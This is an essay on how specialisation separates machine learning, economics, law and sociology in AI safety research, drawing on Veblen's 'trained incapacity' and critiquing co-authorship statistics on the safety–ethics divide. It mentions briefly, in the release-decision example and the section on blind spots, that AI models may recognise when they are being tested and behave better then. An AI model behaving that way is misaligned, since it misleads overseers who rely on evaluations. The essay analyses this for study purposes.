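# Disciplinary specialisation in AI safety: the gaps between machine learning, economics, law and sociology

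## The fields involved in AI safety and why their work overlaps

AI safety is research and practice that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term usually refers mainly to severe risks from advanced systems, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that pursues goals its developers never intended. People in the field study how models behave, test what they can do before a company releases them, and propose laws and company rules. Much of this work depends on facts about people and institutions as well as software. A single problem can therefore raise questions for machine learning, economics, law and sociology, although researchers in those fields mostly work separately.

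### Where AI safety begins and ends

There is no settled definition of what belongs to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest answer, which they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but they find that researchers and organisations often talk and act as if the field were narrower. Some restrict it to catastrophic harm from future systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, defined safety research within machine learning in 2021 with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical work and many proposals for regulation because they do not use an engineer's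 methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the wide definition for two reasons. First, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from, so a boundary between "social" and "catastrophic" harm separates problems that share a cause. Second, the boundary of a field affects which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. They respond to the worry that a wider field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it reduced more harm than other work.

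The practical argument is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities and define the one they favour as the one that ranks projects by expected harm reduction. A community that could do this would reduce more harm, but funders and reviewers cannot observe expected harm reduction. They estimate it with the methods they learned, and an engineer and a sociologist will often reach different estimates.

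The use of the term "AI safety" is still changing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm, and distinguishes it from security, which concerns deliberate attack. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety matter, whereas SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document without satisfying the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that several communities can share without agreeing on what it means. The scope can also change within a single series of publications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100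 experts helped to prepare for governments, covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

Most of those omitted subjects belong to AI ethics, which is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI systems. A typical question is whether a hiring program discriminates against women, and who is responsible if it does. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for old inequities that the system has absorbed and now spreads. The two main AI ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI,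 Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts.

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, stresses that it includes far more than government action, and that the missing pieces of any particular problem may be spread across many disciplines. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) uses an even broader definition from a United Nations report, covering efforts to harness AI's benefits as well as to contain its risks. How broad a definition should be depends on its use. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between definitions for building,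 studying and regulating AI. Definitions for regulation leave the least room for error, because the wording of a statute determines which systems and companies it covers.

AI governance already overlaps with machine learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support governance, including mechanisms that help enforce a rule or show compliance with it.

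### Four disciplines and what they accept as evidence

A discipline is a field with its own training, methods, journals or conferences, and standards of evidence. By that definition, AI safety is closer to a shared problem that people from several disciplines work on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a looser definition, any recognisably cohesive community of researchers, which includes AI safety. The difference matters because, as they note, disciplinary boundaries shape what researchers read, whom they work with and whose findings they take seriously.

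Machine learning researchers build and study programs that learn from data. Their standard evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access can run a model on it and compare the result. They publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and usually post a preprint first. Benchmarks speed up progress and make results easy to compare, but a score is useful only to the extent that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring faults in how they defined, sampled and scored what they were meant to test. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Safety scores have the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful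 Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one number that is commonly read as a measure of a model's safety. Among the models it audited, results on only one of the five benchmarks still varied enough for a question-by-question analysis.

Economists study how people and firms choose when resources are limited, and the combined effects of those choices. They accept both mathematical models and natural experiments as evidence. A model shows what follows from stated assumptions about what people want and know. A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a law that takes effect in one state but not in its neighbour, to separate cause from coincidence. Papers often circulate for years as working papers before a journal like the *American Economic Review* publishes them. This delay is awkward for research on AI, which changes every few months.

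Legal scholars study rules and how courts and agencies apply them. They argue from statutes and precedent, the earlier decisions that bind or guide later ones. They publish in law reviews, and in the United States students edit many of these. Sociologists study groups, organisations and institutions. They run surveys, interview people at length, read archives and spend months inside a workplace, and they publish in books and in journals such as the *American Sociological Review*.

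The fields' standards of evidence clash most plainly over a single case, such as a well-documented accident at one laboratory. A machine learning reviewer will treat the accident as an anecdote, and an economist will ask what would have happened otherwise. For a lawyer, one decided case may settle the question for a whole jurisdiction. A sociologist may spend three years studying the accident, because a large dataset would lose the details of who knew what.

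### A release decision with inconclusive tests

In an invented example of this overlap, a company wants to know whether its language model would help people without scientific training to plan an attack with a pathogen. Its testers set a written planning task for 40 volunteers. Experts judge the plans workable for 9 of the 20 volunteers who may use the model and 6 of the 20 who have only a search engine. The gap is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to +45, so the model may help a great deal or not at all. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points would need about 160 people in each group and two more months. The company must decide whether to release the model now or run the larger trial first.

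Real companies have faced much the same choice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A machine learning researcher would ask what the test measures. A written plan may be poor evidence of whether the person could carry it out in a laboratory, in which case the larger trial would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly common. These are good questions, but answering them may not show how much risk is worth taking.

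An economist would ask who bears the cost of an error. Suppose the delay would cost the company $100 million, and releasing now adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss to society is then $500 million, five times the cost of waiting. But the company cannot lose more than it owns. If it owns $20 billion, its own expected loss is $20 million, so releasing now looks better for the company than waiting. Economists call the rest of the expected loss an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a probability that the trial of 40 people cannot supply, so someone who saw only the arithmetic would be far too confident in it.

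If somebody does use the model in an attack, lawyers will ask who is liable. The answer may depend on whether the company took reasonable care, whether it could foresee the misuse, and whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of responsibility. The trial itself could become evidence in court, since it shows that the company knew of a possible danger. A lawyer who thought only about the company's legal risk might therefore advise it to run fewer tests or write less down, which would make it safer in court but leave it knowing less about its own product.

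A sociologist would ask how the organisation handles bad news. Suppose the tester writes that she cannot rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. Her manager, whose bonus depends on the launch date, shortens this to "no significant effect". That is true in the statistical sense, but the directors take it to mean that the model gives attackers no substantial help. Interviews with the testers might reveal the change. But even if everyone reports their results candidly, the company can still release a dangerous model if the test measures the wrong thing.

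The directors also could not get four separate opinions and then combine them, because some of the opinions depend on others. The economist needs a probability from the testers and a limit on damages from the lawyer. Liability will deter the directors only if they hear about the risk, which depends on what the manager includes in his summary.

### Three kinds of gap

When people complain that fields do not talk to each other, they may mean any of three things. One is that researchers from different fields do not collaborate. Roytburg and Miller studied a co-authorship network, which links two researchers if they have written a paper together, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, and those with a technical focus reported less collaboration across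 disciplines than the others did.

A gap can also exist between papers, when authors do not use another field's results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the safety and ethics papers they examined as disengaged from the other area. Neither this figure nor the co-authorship figure measures the gap between machine learning and economics, law or sociology, because safety and ethics each draw on several disciplines and computer scientists work in both.

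Finally, a gap can arise when the people making a decision leave out a relevant field. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, argues that governing institutions need more technical staff to set priorities, turn them into workable policy and enforce them. The invented company might have the opposite problem, with plenty of engineers at the release meeting and nobody who studies organisations.

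Even when specialists from different fields work together or papers combine those fields, decisions may still not draw on their combined expertise. A company could employ specialists from all four fields and have them write a joint report, then set a model's release date in a meeting that none of them attends. Conversely, a regulator can make good use of a machine learning result even if no lawyer worked with the people who produced it.

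Specialisation is still reasonable, because it takes years to learn to design a sound trial or to read case law well, and somebody who tries to do both may do neither properly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more contact between safety and ethics, accept that separate communities can pursue lines of inquiry that would be diluted if the two were forced together. Their 95.4% therefore cannot be a count of defective papers, since a paper on making image classifiers resist tampering, for example, may have no reason to discuss fairness.

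Problems arise when a conclusion in one field rests on an unchecked claim that belongs to another. Such claims may go unchecked because of what the economist Thorstein Veblen called trained incapacity, in which training leaves a person unable to see what lies outside it. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, a branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing why a model gave a certain answer. Its researchers assumed that people who saw the explanations would make better decisions with the model's help. When other researchers tested this claim about human behaviour, they found that explanations can make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

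## Trained incapacity: how expertise can hide what lies outside it

Trained incapacity is one possible reason why the explainable AI researchers did not test their own assumption about users. The idea began as an economist's remark about businessmen in 1914, and he doubted that it was the main explanation even in their case.

### Veblen's businessmen

Thorstein Veblen coined the phrase "trained incapacity" in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914), where he described how large-scale industry had separated making goods from selling them. Owners of big companies spent their working lives on finance and left the plant to others. They became steadily worse at judging technical questions but kept the final say because they owned the plant.

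Some owners noticed this and hired "efficiency engineers", who were supposed to understand both machinery and accounts. Veblen thought hiring them changed little, because owners valued the engineers for their accounting and still judged efficiency by net profit. A university or laboratory can make the same mistake if it recruits from another field but picks candidates who already think like the people hiring them.

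Veblen thought that workers, employers and financiers all obstructed the industry they depended on by pursuing money within the accepted rules. He attributed this partly to trained incapacity, but suggested that the larger part might be a habitual and "conventionally rightful" disregard of everything except money. On that account, people could see that a decision would damage production, but by convention they did not consider this their concern. Veblen thought incapacity explained more about businessmen than about workmen, because businessmen spent more of their day judging things by price.

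A page later, Veblen mentioned another possible cause. An owner might know exactly what the plant needed but be unable to pay for it, and so have to choose knowingly between bad options. Veblen did not try to settle which cause mattered most, because he thought the effect on habits would be much the same. Somebody who bargains all day comes to rate work by its price, whatever made him start bargaining. This makes the causes hard to separate later. For example, a researcher who narrows her interests at 30 to get a job may find at 50 that she can no longer widen them.

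Veblen (1918), in *The Higher Learning in America*, applied the idea to education without using the phrase. In a footnote on schools of commerce he wrote that their specialisation, like any other, draws attention away from other subjects, "thereby widening the candidate's field of ignorance" as it makes him better at his specialty. Elsewhere in the book he explained professors' narrowness differently. Critics had alleged that rich donors constrained what social scientists could conclude. Veblen answered, with some malice, that no constraint was needed, since universities promoted people whose views were already conventional. If he was right, some narrowness comes from selection and would exist without any training. He admitted that he was describing what would happen if business principles ruled universities completely, and that real universities were a compromise.

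### The phrase after Veblen

After a long search, the sociologist Robert Stallings concluded that sociologists had wrongly credited Veblen with the phrase "trained incapacity", and in 2003 he challenged anyone to find it in Veblen's published works. In *Trained Incapacity*, Wais answered by citing page 347 of Veblen's 1914 book, and credited John Gagnon with finding it there. She misquotes Veblen's "rightful" disregard as "righteous". She also calls Stallings's piece an address to the American Sociological Association, but her bibliography lists it as a column in *Unscheduled Events*, which Peek's *Presidential Address* (2018) identifies as the newsletter of the International Sociological Association's committee on disasters.

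The confusion is understandable, because many readers would have met the phrase "trained incapacity" in the work of the literary theorist Kenneth Burke, who could not remember where he had found it. Burke gave it a section of *Permanence and Change* (1935), defining it as the condition in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example was chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when the farmer later rings the same bell to punish them. Wais points out that Burke applied the idea to everybody, whereas Veblen had confined it to business. Burke liked the idea partly because it did not require hidden motives, such as the chickens refusing to face reality. But his definition leaves out the disregard that Veblen thought might matter more.

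The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "trained incapacity" in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). He wanted to explain how an efficient organisation produces foolish decisions. The organisation needs officials who behave reliably, so it encourages devotion to the rules. To be safe, it encourages more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge stronger than the expected load. Officials come to treat the rules as ends in themselves and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

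Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship, with an American expedition, to a region that Americans claimed.

This may not be a case of incapacity. The bureau said that treating the expedition's base as American soil would mean ruling on an international question outside its authority. Its officials had apparently noticed the oddity and decided that it was not theirs to resolve, which is closer to Veblen's disregard. Merton did not rely on incapacity alone. He noted that pensions, salary steps and promotion by seniority reward officials for conforming. He also thought self-interest was too easy an explanation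 for their resistance to change, because officials take pride in their craft and dislike changes imposed by others.

Herman Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, preferred the term "educated incapacity". In *The Expert and Educated Incapacity*, he defines it as a learned inability to understand or even perceive a problem. He does not object to the training, because society needs the skills. But he makes a bolder claim than Veblen, arguing that experts are often less likely than an amateur to see a solution that lies outside the framework they learned. His example is doctors, who are often the last to accept a new cure that conflicts with established medical ideas. Kahn also credits Veblen with the view that training in engineering or sociology causes the inability, but the engineers in the 1914 passage are narrowed by their concern with money.

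### How a skill becomes a blind spot

These writers describe different parts of one process, which begins with repetition. People who repeat a task get faster, largely because they stop deliberating over each step. In an 1898 essay that Wais quotes, Veblen argued that what people do habitually determines "what they can think and know easily".

With practice, people learn which features of a situation predict success and stop looking at the rest. A machine learning researcher may learn to look first at benchmark scores, after years in which a higher score really did mean a better program.

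Habit also affects which questions seem worth asking. Veblen wrote in 1898 that a community comes to approve of whatever fits its usual way of thinking, so students learn from their teachers what a sensible question looks like. *The Instinct of Workmanship* gives the example of scientists who were used to tracing mechanical sequences and lost interest in how matter was created. The doctrine of creation, Veblen claimed, "died by neglect, not by confutation". He also claimed that physicists had set out to prove the conservation of energy with experiments that already assumed it. Whether or not he was fair to the physicists, a shared assumption can get into the design of the test meant to check it.

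So far the narrow attention has done no harm, and it may be a large advantage. It fails when conditions change in a way that the familiar signal doesn't reflect. Suppose that models start to recognise when they are being tested and behave better during tests. The researcher's safety scores go up, as they would if the models had become safer, and she concludes as usual that they have.

The harm depends on how soon a researcher discovers her mistake. Burke's chickens discover theirs immediately. Burke thought people persist in error longer because their problems are more complicated, which makes it harder to see what they need to change. A researcher can publish for years on a measure that has stopped working, especially if her reviewers trained on the same measure.

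Narrow attention makes people miss a problem, but if their sense of the proper question is narrow, they may notice it and think it belongs to someone else. The same training produces both faults, so it is not surprising that Veblen could not say how much was incapacity and how much was disregard.

### Four explanations for one omission

The explanation researchers in the earlier example may have left the effect on users unstudied for any of four reasons. Perhaps it never occurred to them that this effect was an open question, which would be trained incapacity. Perhaps they knew that psychologists studied such effects but thought the studies not rigorous enough to count, which would be disregard. They may have respected the studies but preferred to invent a new method because it would lead to publications and jobs sooner, which would be a career incentive. Or they may have wanted to run a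 study but had no participants, no money and nobody who knew how to design one, which would be lack of access. The first two explanations come from Veblen, and his "choice of evils" is loosely related to the other two.

All four would have produced the same paper, with a new method and no users in it, so counting citations or co-authors cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, we need to know what the researchers thought, or what happens when someone changes their circumstances.

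| Explanation | What the researcher would honestly say about the omission | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained incapacity | "I hadn't thought of that", or "I don't see why it matters" | A prompt, if the trouble is attention; new training, if it is understanding |
| Disregard | An accurate account of the other field's work, with a reason for discounting it | Evidence that meets the researcher's own standards, or a change in those standards |
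| Career incentive | "It matters, but it wouldn't help me get a job" | Different rewards from journals, funders or employers |
| Lack of access | "It matters, and I couldn't find the people or the money" | Money, time, participants or a collaborator, with rewards unchanged |

People do not always answer interviews and surveys honestly, and a shortage of time is a polite excuse for ignoring work they think is poor. Incapacity is a worse problem, because people cannot report something they have never noticed. Merton thought that members of a group seldom fully realise that their training has this effect. A survey that finds many complaints about money and few about blind spots may therefore be accurate about money but provide very little evidence of how common blind spots are.

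Experiments would be more convincing. A funder could offer free participants and an experienced collaborator to half its grant-holders, chosen by lottery. If those researchers start studying users and the others do not, lack of access was holding them back. To test career incentives, one could compare researchers' work before and after they get permanent posts, which leave them with less to lose. This comparison is weaker because by then they have also had longer to form the habits that Veblen described.

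A negative result would be harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher lacks participants and also believes that user studies would damage her career. If one experiment gave her free participants and another changed the promotion rules, neither would show an effect, although she would start studying users if both obstacles were removed. The explanations therefore can't be treated as shares that add up to 100%, and a serious test would have to remove obstacles together.

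### Whether trained incapacity can be shown to be wrong

Trained incapacity is a convenient charge to make against an opponent. If an expert rejects an outsider's point, the outsider can say that the expert's training keeps him from seeing it, and can treat his protests as further proof. Used this way, the term doesn't explain why the two disagree.

Kahn ends up using the term this way. He begins with a testable claim about experts and amateurs. He then says that educated incapacity in the United States comes mainly from the atmosphere of leading universities, particularly their psychology, sociology and history departments, and that people from this background have trouble with reality on subjects such as national security, welfare and race. These subjects are politically disputed, and although Kahn concedes that other groups may be just as biased, he offers no way to tell an academic who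 cannot see his point from one who has seen it and disagrees.

In the comments beneath Wais's essay, a reader called Ed accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of narrow vision for writing that nothing fundamental separates human history from physical history. Ed objected that humans have language, art and law. Tom Wright, an English teacher who had studied evolution for years, replied that Wilson was correct by a biologist's standards. By Wright's figure, humans share 98.4% of their genetic information with chimpanzees, and most of the differences Ed listed are social. Wright accepted that someone who studies rhetoric would reasonably call language a fundamental difference. He had trained in both fields and could give both answers, and he concluded that looking at something differently does not show incapacity.

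That seems right, and it suggests that anyone diagnosing a trained incapacity should at least show that the expert cannot state the other view, not just that he does not accept it.

A proper test also has to separate trained incapacity from ignorance. A machine learning researcher who knows nothing about contract law is in the same position as a baker who knows nothing about it, and neither case needs a theory of training to explain it. Trained incapacity means that training makes people worse at noticing something they would otherwise have noticed. This is the prediction in Kahn's comparison between experts and amateurs, and it could easily be false.

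Burke wrote that trained incapacity "seems to be experimentally verifiable". To test it, a graduate programme could admit 100 of 200 qualified applicants by lottery (all numbers here are invented). Before the course, all 200 read a plan for an AI system whose flaw lies in how staff will use it, and 40% spot the flaw. Two years later, they all read a similar plan. If 40% of those not admitted spot the flaw but only 15% of the graduates do, a gap of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 37), the training has probably made the graduates worse at spotting such flaws. If both groups stay near 40%, the claim that training causes incapacity fails for that programme and that kind of flaw.

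Without the lottery, graduates might do worse than the general public simply because narrow people apply or because universities prefer them, which is Veblen's point about selection. The experimenter could then ask the graduates who missed the flaw how the staff might react to the system. If most of them now find the flaw, the course narrowed their attention but left their understanding intact. Graduates who describe the flaw correctly but call it unimportant are disregarding it. If graduates still cannot see the flaw after someone explains it, that would support the strongest form of the theory, which I expect to be the rarest.

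### What specialists gain by leaving things out

Even if specialists did badly in an experiment of this kind, that would not show that they should have trained more broadly. Suppose a field takes five years to master and the knowledge it requires grows by 2% a year. After 35 years, it takes ten years to master. A student can then train for twice as long, or learn half the field and work with somebody who knows the other half. Mastering a second field of the same size as well would take her 20 years in total. In practice, researchers discard old material and teachers find shorter ways to teach the rest, so the growth is slower and less regular. But wherever knowledge accumulates faster than teaching improves, people must either start their careers later or know a smaller share of their field.

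Leaving things out can also be good method. Scott (2005), in *Sociology and Its Others*, observes that economists study prices and markets with little reference to the social relations behind them, and that this is workable because markets are independent enough of those relations. An economist could not finish a model that included every household and friendship. The omission becomes a fault only when something left out starts to affect the answer, as when the farmer changes the meaning of the bell.

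Scott thinks the boundaries between disciplines come from history and from bargaining between groups of academics, not from any logical division of knowledge. Yet he wants sociology to keep a core of shared ideas, because its new specialisms draw on it. A discipline without a core would have less to offer a collaborator. Research on gender, for example, first changed sociology's own theories, and scholars in other disciplines then adopted the new way of thinking.

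### Gaps that no individual causes

In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what he called the fish-scale model of omniscience. Many narrow researchers could cover a large subject without gaps if each overlapped a little with the next, like the scales on a fish. Departments disrupt this pattern when they bring together specialists who work on the same topics.

If 12 topics ran in a line from algorithm design to court procedure, six researchers who could each handle three neighbouring topics could spread out and cover them all with some overlap. But suppose a computer science department hired three of them and a law school hired the other three. Both would want people who could teach the core courses and whose work the existing staff could judge. The computer scientists would end up covering topics 1 to 4 and the lawyers topics 9 to 12. Nobody would work on topics 5 to 8, even though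 each researcher would still cover three topics.

Departments can be very lopsided. Scott cites a 1968 survey of almost 1,000 sociologists in Britain, of whom 121 specialised in industry, industrial relations or organisations, one in feminism and one in the sociology of sea bathing. The survey cannot show whether the others were unable to see gender as a subject, thought it unimportant or had no reason to expect a job in it. Work missing from one department may also be done in another. Political sociology almost vanished from British sociology departments because political scientists had taken over its questions.

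If clustering is the cause, broader training will not help much, since departments could hire the broader graduates for the same core topics. According to *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* (Hodgson, 2022), Campbell rejected unbounded interdisciplinarity and argued instead for focused specialisms that cross disciplinary boundaries. In AI safety, such a specialist might know how courts treat statistical evidence about software, but little else in law or computer science. She would be as narrow as her colleagues and could do the work on topics 5 to 8. She would have difficulty getting hired, however, because neither the computer scientists nor the lawyers could judge all of her work. Moving between fields also has measurable drawbacks.

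## AI safety and AI ethics: two literatures that seldom meet

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is the best-measured one in research on AI harms, and it is partly a gap between disciplines. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and to a community that wants to reduce the risk of human extinction. Members of the two fields have also quarrelled in public, so some may be avoiding each other on purpose.

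### What each side holds against the other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most heated criticism came from researchers who also work on the harms of AI. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

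According to what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, effort spent on preventing extinction takes limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems harm today, many of them from marginalised groups. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes critical scholars who reject speculative futures and put surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias first. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction helps technology companies by making their products sound powerful and letting executives call for regulation of future machines while questions about copyright and surveillance are postponed.

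Whether safety research takes money or attention from ethics research is an empirical question. If a donor who gives $10 million to prevent extinction would otherwise have given it to pandemic research, ethics researchers have lost nothing. Political attention is probably scarcer than money. If a parliamentary committee has time for only four hearings on AI, a hearing on rogue AI may well replace one on hiring software. Some people in AI safety deny that their field has the larger share of resources, and Bristow and colleagues list competition for resources among the disputes that evidence could narrow. Separately, companies could profit from talk of extinction even if the danger were real, and some ethics researchers ask only that safety researchers admit this.

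The opposite complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics researchers make recommendations too vague to implement. An engineer told to make a model "just" does not know what to change in its training. One answer is that engineers are often the wrong audience. Legislators should decide whether the police buy facial recognition at all, and they do not need a formula to do so. Another answer is that "alignment", the central term of AI safety, is no more precise. Bristow and colleagues point out that it leaves open whether a system should follow people's goals, their interests or the preferences their choices reveal, and how it should combine the preferences of people who disagree. Ethics researchers have also tried to make fairness precise, although they have not agreed on how to measure it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 319 papers under the lack of a suitable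 fairness measure.

Safety researchers and their critics each think the other side has the burden of proof. Safety researchers complain that critics dismiss catastrophic risk without arguing against it, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". The critics reply that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and do not explain how the catastrophes would happen.

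The divide rests partly on a disagreement about facts. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI safety generally expect continued progress to eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, whereas people in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Someone who puts the probability at 10% has good reason to put a lot of effort into prevention, and someone who puts it at one in a million has good reason to work on other problems, without either being narrow-minded. The two groups may also differ in values, so researchers who agreed on every probability could still disagree about what to work on. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, since it counts everybody's interests equally and includes future generations. The ethics agenda gives more weight to people who are already badly off.

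Some of the complaints are about people more than ideas. Critics say that safety researchers are mostly white men from elite universities and affluent, secular backgrounds, and that this leaves them unable to appreciate other concerns. This is a charge of trained incapacity that adds upbringing as a cause, and it is as hard to refute as any other such charge. People in AI safety, in turn, have dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status, which is an example of disregard. It is hard to tell how common such remarks are, because Bristow and colleagues rely heavily on press articles, blogs and social media, and withheld some references to protect the people involved.

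### Who writes with whom

If the quarrel involved only a few loud people, it would hardly affect who collaborates. Roytburg and Miller tested this on their co-authorship network by measuring homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing", which left 11,831 papers. In a trial on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers that should have been excluded. The ethics terms did worse, at 80% and 56%. Because the search matched so many irrelevant papers, they had a language model screen the remaining papers, which left 6,442.

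Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for agreement between the two. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But 0.925 is 111 divided by 120, the raw share of cases in which they agreed, so the true kappa must be lower. The filter still looks adequate, since each person agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

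Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by search terms alone. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as safety, one that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and one that matched both counted as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. Of these, 1,233 were safety authors, 1,003 were ethics authors and 2,328 were mixed.

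Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links join two authors from the same group. If the 2,236 pure authors chose partners at random, about 51% of their links would do so. This rough benchmark ignores the mixed authors, but the difference suggests that authors strongly prefer to work within their own group.

The 83.1% for the whole network is higher than the figure for either group alone (73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors), so it cannot be an average of the two. The difference apparently arises from how links between the groups are counted. Roytburg and Miller do not state their denominators, but it is possible to work them out. Suppose that of every 100 links, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join a safety author to an ethics author. Those 17 links are included in both groups' denominators, which gives about 47/64 for safety and 36/53 for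 ethics, but they are counted only once across the whole network, which gives 83/100. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, the homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing the best-connected authors.

This means that the calculation had only two groups, but it cannot have excluded all the mixed authors. By the definitions above, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100% homophily. Roytburg and Miller must have placed at least some mixed authors in one of the two groups, perhaps according to which terms were more common in their papers.

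A more serious difficulty is that the papers co-authors share help determine both their labels. Suppose two authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and choose each paper's topic by tossing a coin. If each author's label is the topic of most of their papers, the two labels will match 62.5% of the time, even though neither author prefers either topic. If they share two of the three papers, the figure is 75%. The 51% benchmark is therefore too low. Roytburg and Miller also compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling breaks the connection between joint papers and labels, so this comparison has the same problem. A fairer test would label each author by the papers written without the other. Roytburg and Miller's code and data are public, so anyone could run it.

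There is some evidence that authors move between the subjects fairly freely. Only 9% of authors with one paper were mixed, against 51% of those with more. If an author's two papers were drawn at random from the collection, the author would be mixed about 59% of the time, and the chance figure is higher for authors with more than two papers. Authors with more than one paper therefore stick to one side more than chance would predict, but not nearly as much as one might infer from the 83.1% figure. The search terms may exaggerate the movement, because "transparency" was on the ethics list and a safety researcher who used the word once could count as mixed.

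Roytburg and Miller also examined who connects the two groups by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors whatever they study. *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps 200 papers, all on safety, also describes a small group holding the network together.

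Roytburg and Miller add that the connections are exceptionally fragile, but their own table gives little support for this. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains. Removing the 200 best-connected people lowered this share to 50.8%, a drop of 37 points. The drop was larger in both comparisons, at 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 in networks with randomly rewired links. The abstract also attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, whereas the table ranks authors. The mistake remains in the version published in July 2026.

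The figures for how far apart people are give a more modest picture. Within five steps, where each step goes from one author to a co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. In Roytburg and Miller's first version, from December 2025, a further table breaks this down:

| Pairs of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
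|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant. This looks more like a dense community beside a loose one than two closed communities. The published version omits the table.

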